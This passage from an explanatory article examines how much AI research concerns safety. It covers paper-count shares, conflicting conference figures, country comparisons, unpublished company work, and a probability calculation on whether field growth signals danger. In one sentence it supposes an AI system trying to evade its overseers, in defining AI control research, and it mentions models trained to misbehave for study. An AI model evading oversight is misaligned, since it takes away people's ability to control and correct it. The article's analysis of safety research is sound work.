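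The gap between the number of safety papers and other AI papers can widen even while safety's share rises. If a field grows from 100 papers to 200 and its safety papers from two to six, safety's share rises from 2% to 3%, but the number of other papers also rises from 98 to 194. Safety research is catching up when measured by share, but it could be seen as falling behind if each new AI method needs its own safety research.

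The conference figures appear to conflict. Stanford HAI describes the share of responsible AI papers as flat since 2019, although at the AAAI conference it fell from about 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports a rise from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Definitions probably explain most of the difference. Stanford HAI found 162 papers on security and safety at its six conferences in 2019, while the narrower analysis found only nine safety papers at three conferences. Research on advanced AI may have grown while fairness, privacy and older work on reliability became a smaller part of the total. The 25-fold rise starts from so few papers that counting 20 more papers from 2019 as safety research would reduce it to less than ninefold.

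Country comparisons of safety research are even less reliable. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers from the United States halved from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while its count from China rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI research generally, but it seems at least as likely that analysts changed how they identified authors' countries.

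### Safety work outside the paper counts

Much safety research appears in company reports, preprints and forum posts rather than conference papers. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three machine learning conferences, only nine concerned control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it tried to evade its overseers. Five concerned model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. Both subjects are active outside these conferences, so the low counts partly reflect where researchers publish.

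Companies leave some safety work unpublished, but they also keep much of their other research secret, so safety's share of their papers could be higher or lower than its share of their research. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 equally sized projects, 50 of them on safety, might publish half of its safety projects and a tenth of the others. It would then release 25 safety papers and 95 others, so safety would make up 21% of its papers but 5% of its research.

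Publication counts can understate a company's safety work if its safety staff mostly write forum posts that analysts don't count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* measures the share of safety work in what AI companies publish, but its author warns that that share may have little connection to the companies' real priorities. A better measure would include the staff and computing power that each company devotes to safety, which outsiders can rarely see.

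In 2026 only 150 of 954 safety papers examined at ICLR and ICML had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth came from other researchers. The wider field may have begun to take safety seriously, or researchers may have learned to describe ordinary work in terms of safety. The analysis recommends paying more attention to the quality and relevance of papers than to their number.

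The share of AI papers about safety can reveal neglected subjects and changes in researchers' interests, but no share is enough in itself to make AI safe. One successful method for controlling advanced AI could matter more than thousands of papers, while a problem that nobody can solve would remain dangerous even if half the field worked on it. Judging whether safety is keeping up requires evidence that safeguards work on current models.

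### Whether rapid growth is a sign of danger

Some growth in AI research could increase risk. With more researchers and companies in the field, somebody is more likely to discover a dangerous capability, and governments have more organisations to monitor. Competition may also lead companies to spend less time testing their models.

But a larger field has more people who can find faults and develop safeguards, and many of its papers concern uses such as medical imaging. The number of AI papers grew more slowly in 2024 while the best models improved faster, so a paper count would be a poor warning system.

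A simple calculation shows how little the growth of the field reveals by itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on a dangerous course. They would expect to see rapid growth in papers with a probability of 95% if it is, and 85% if it is not. After seeing rapid growth, they should raise their estimate to

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.85) = 22%

These probabilities are invented, but any two that are close together would give a similar result. Growth in papers is likely whether AI proves dangerous or beneficial, so it should change few people's minds. Tests of what models can do and whether people can reliably control them are much stronger evidence.
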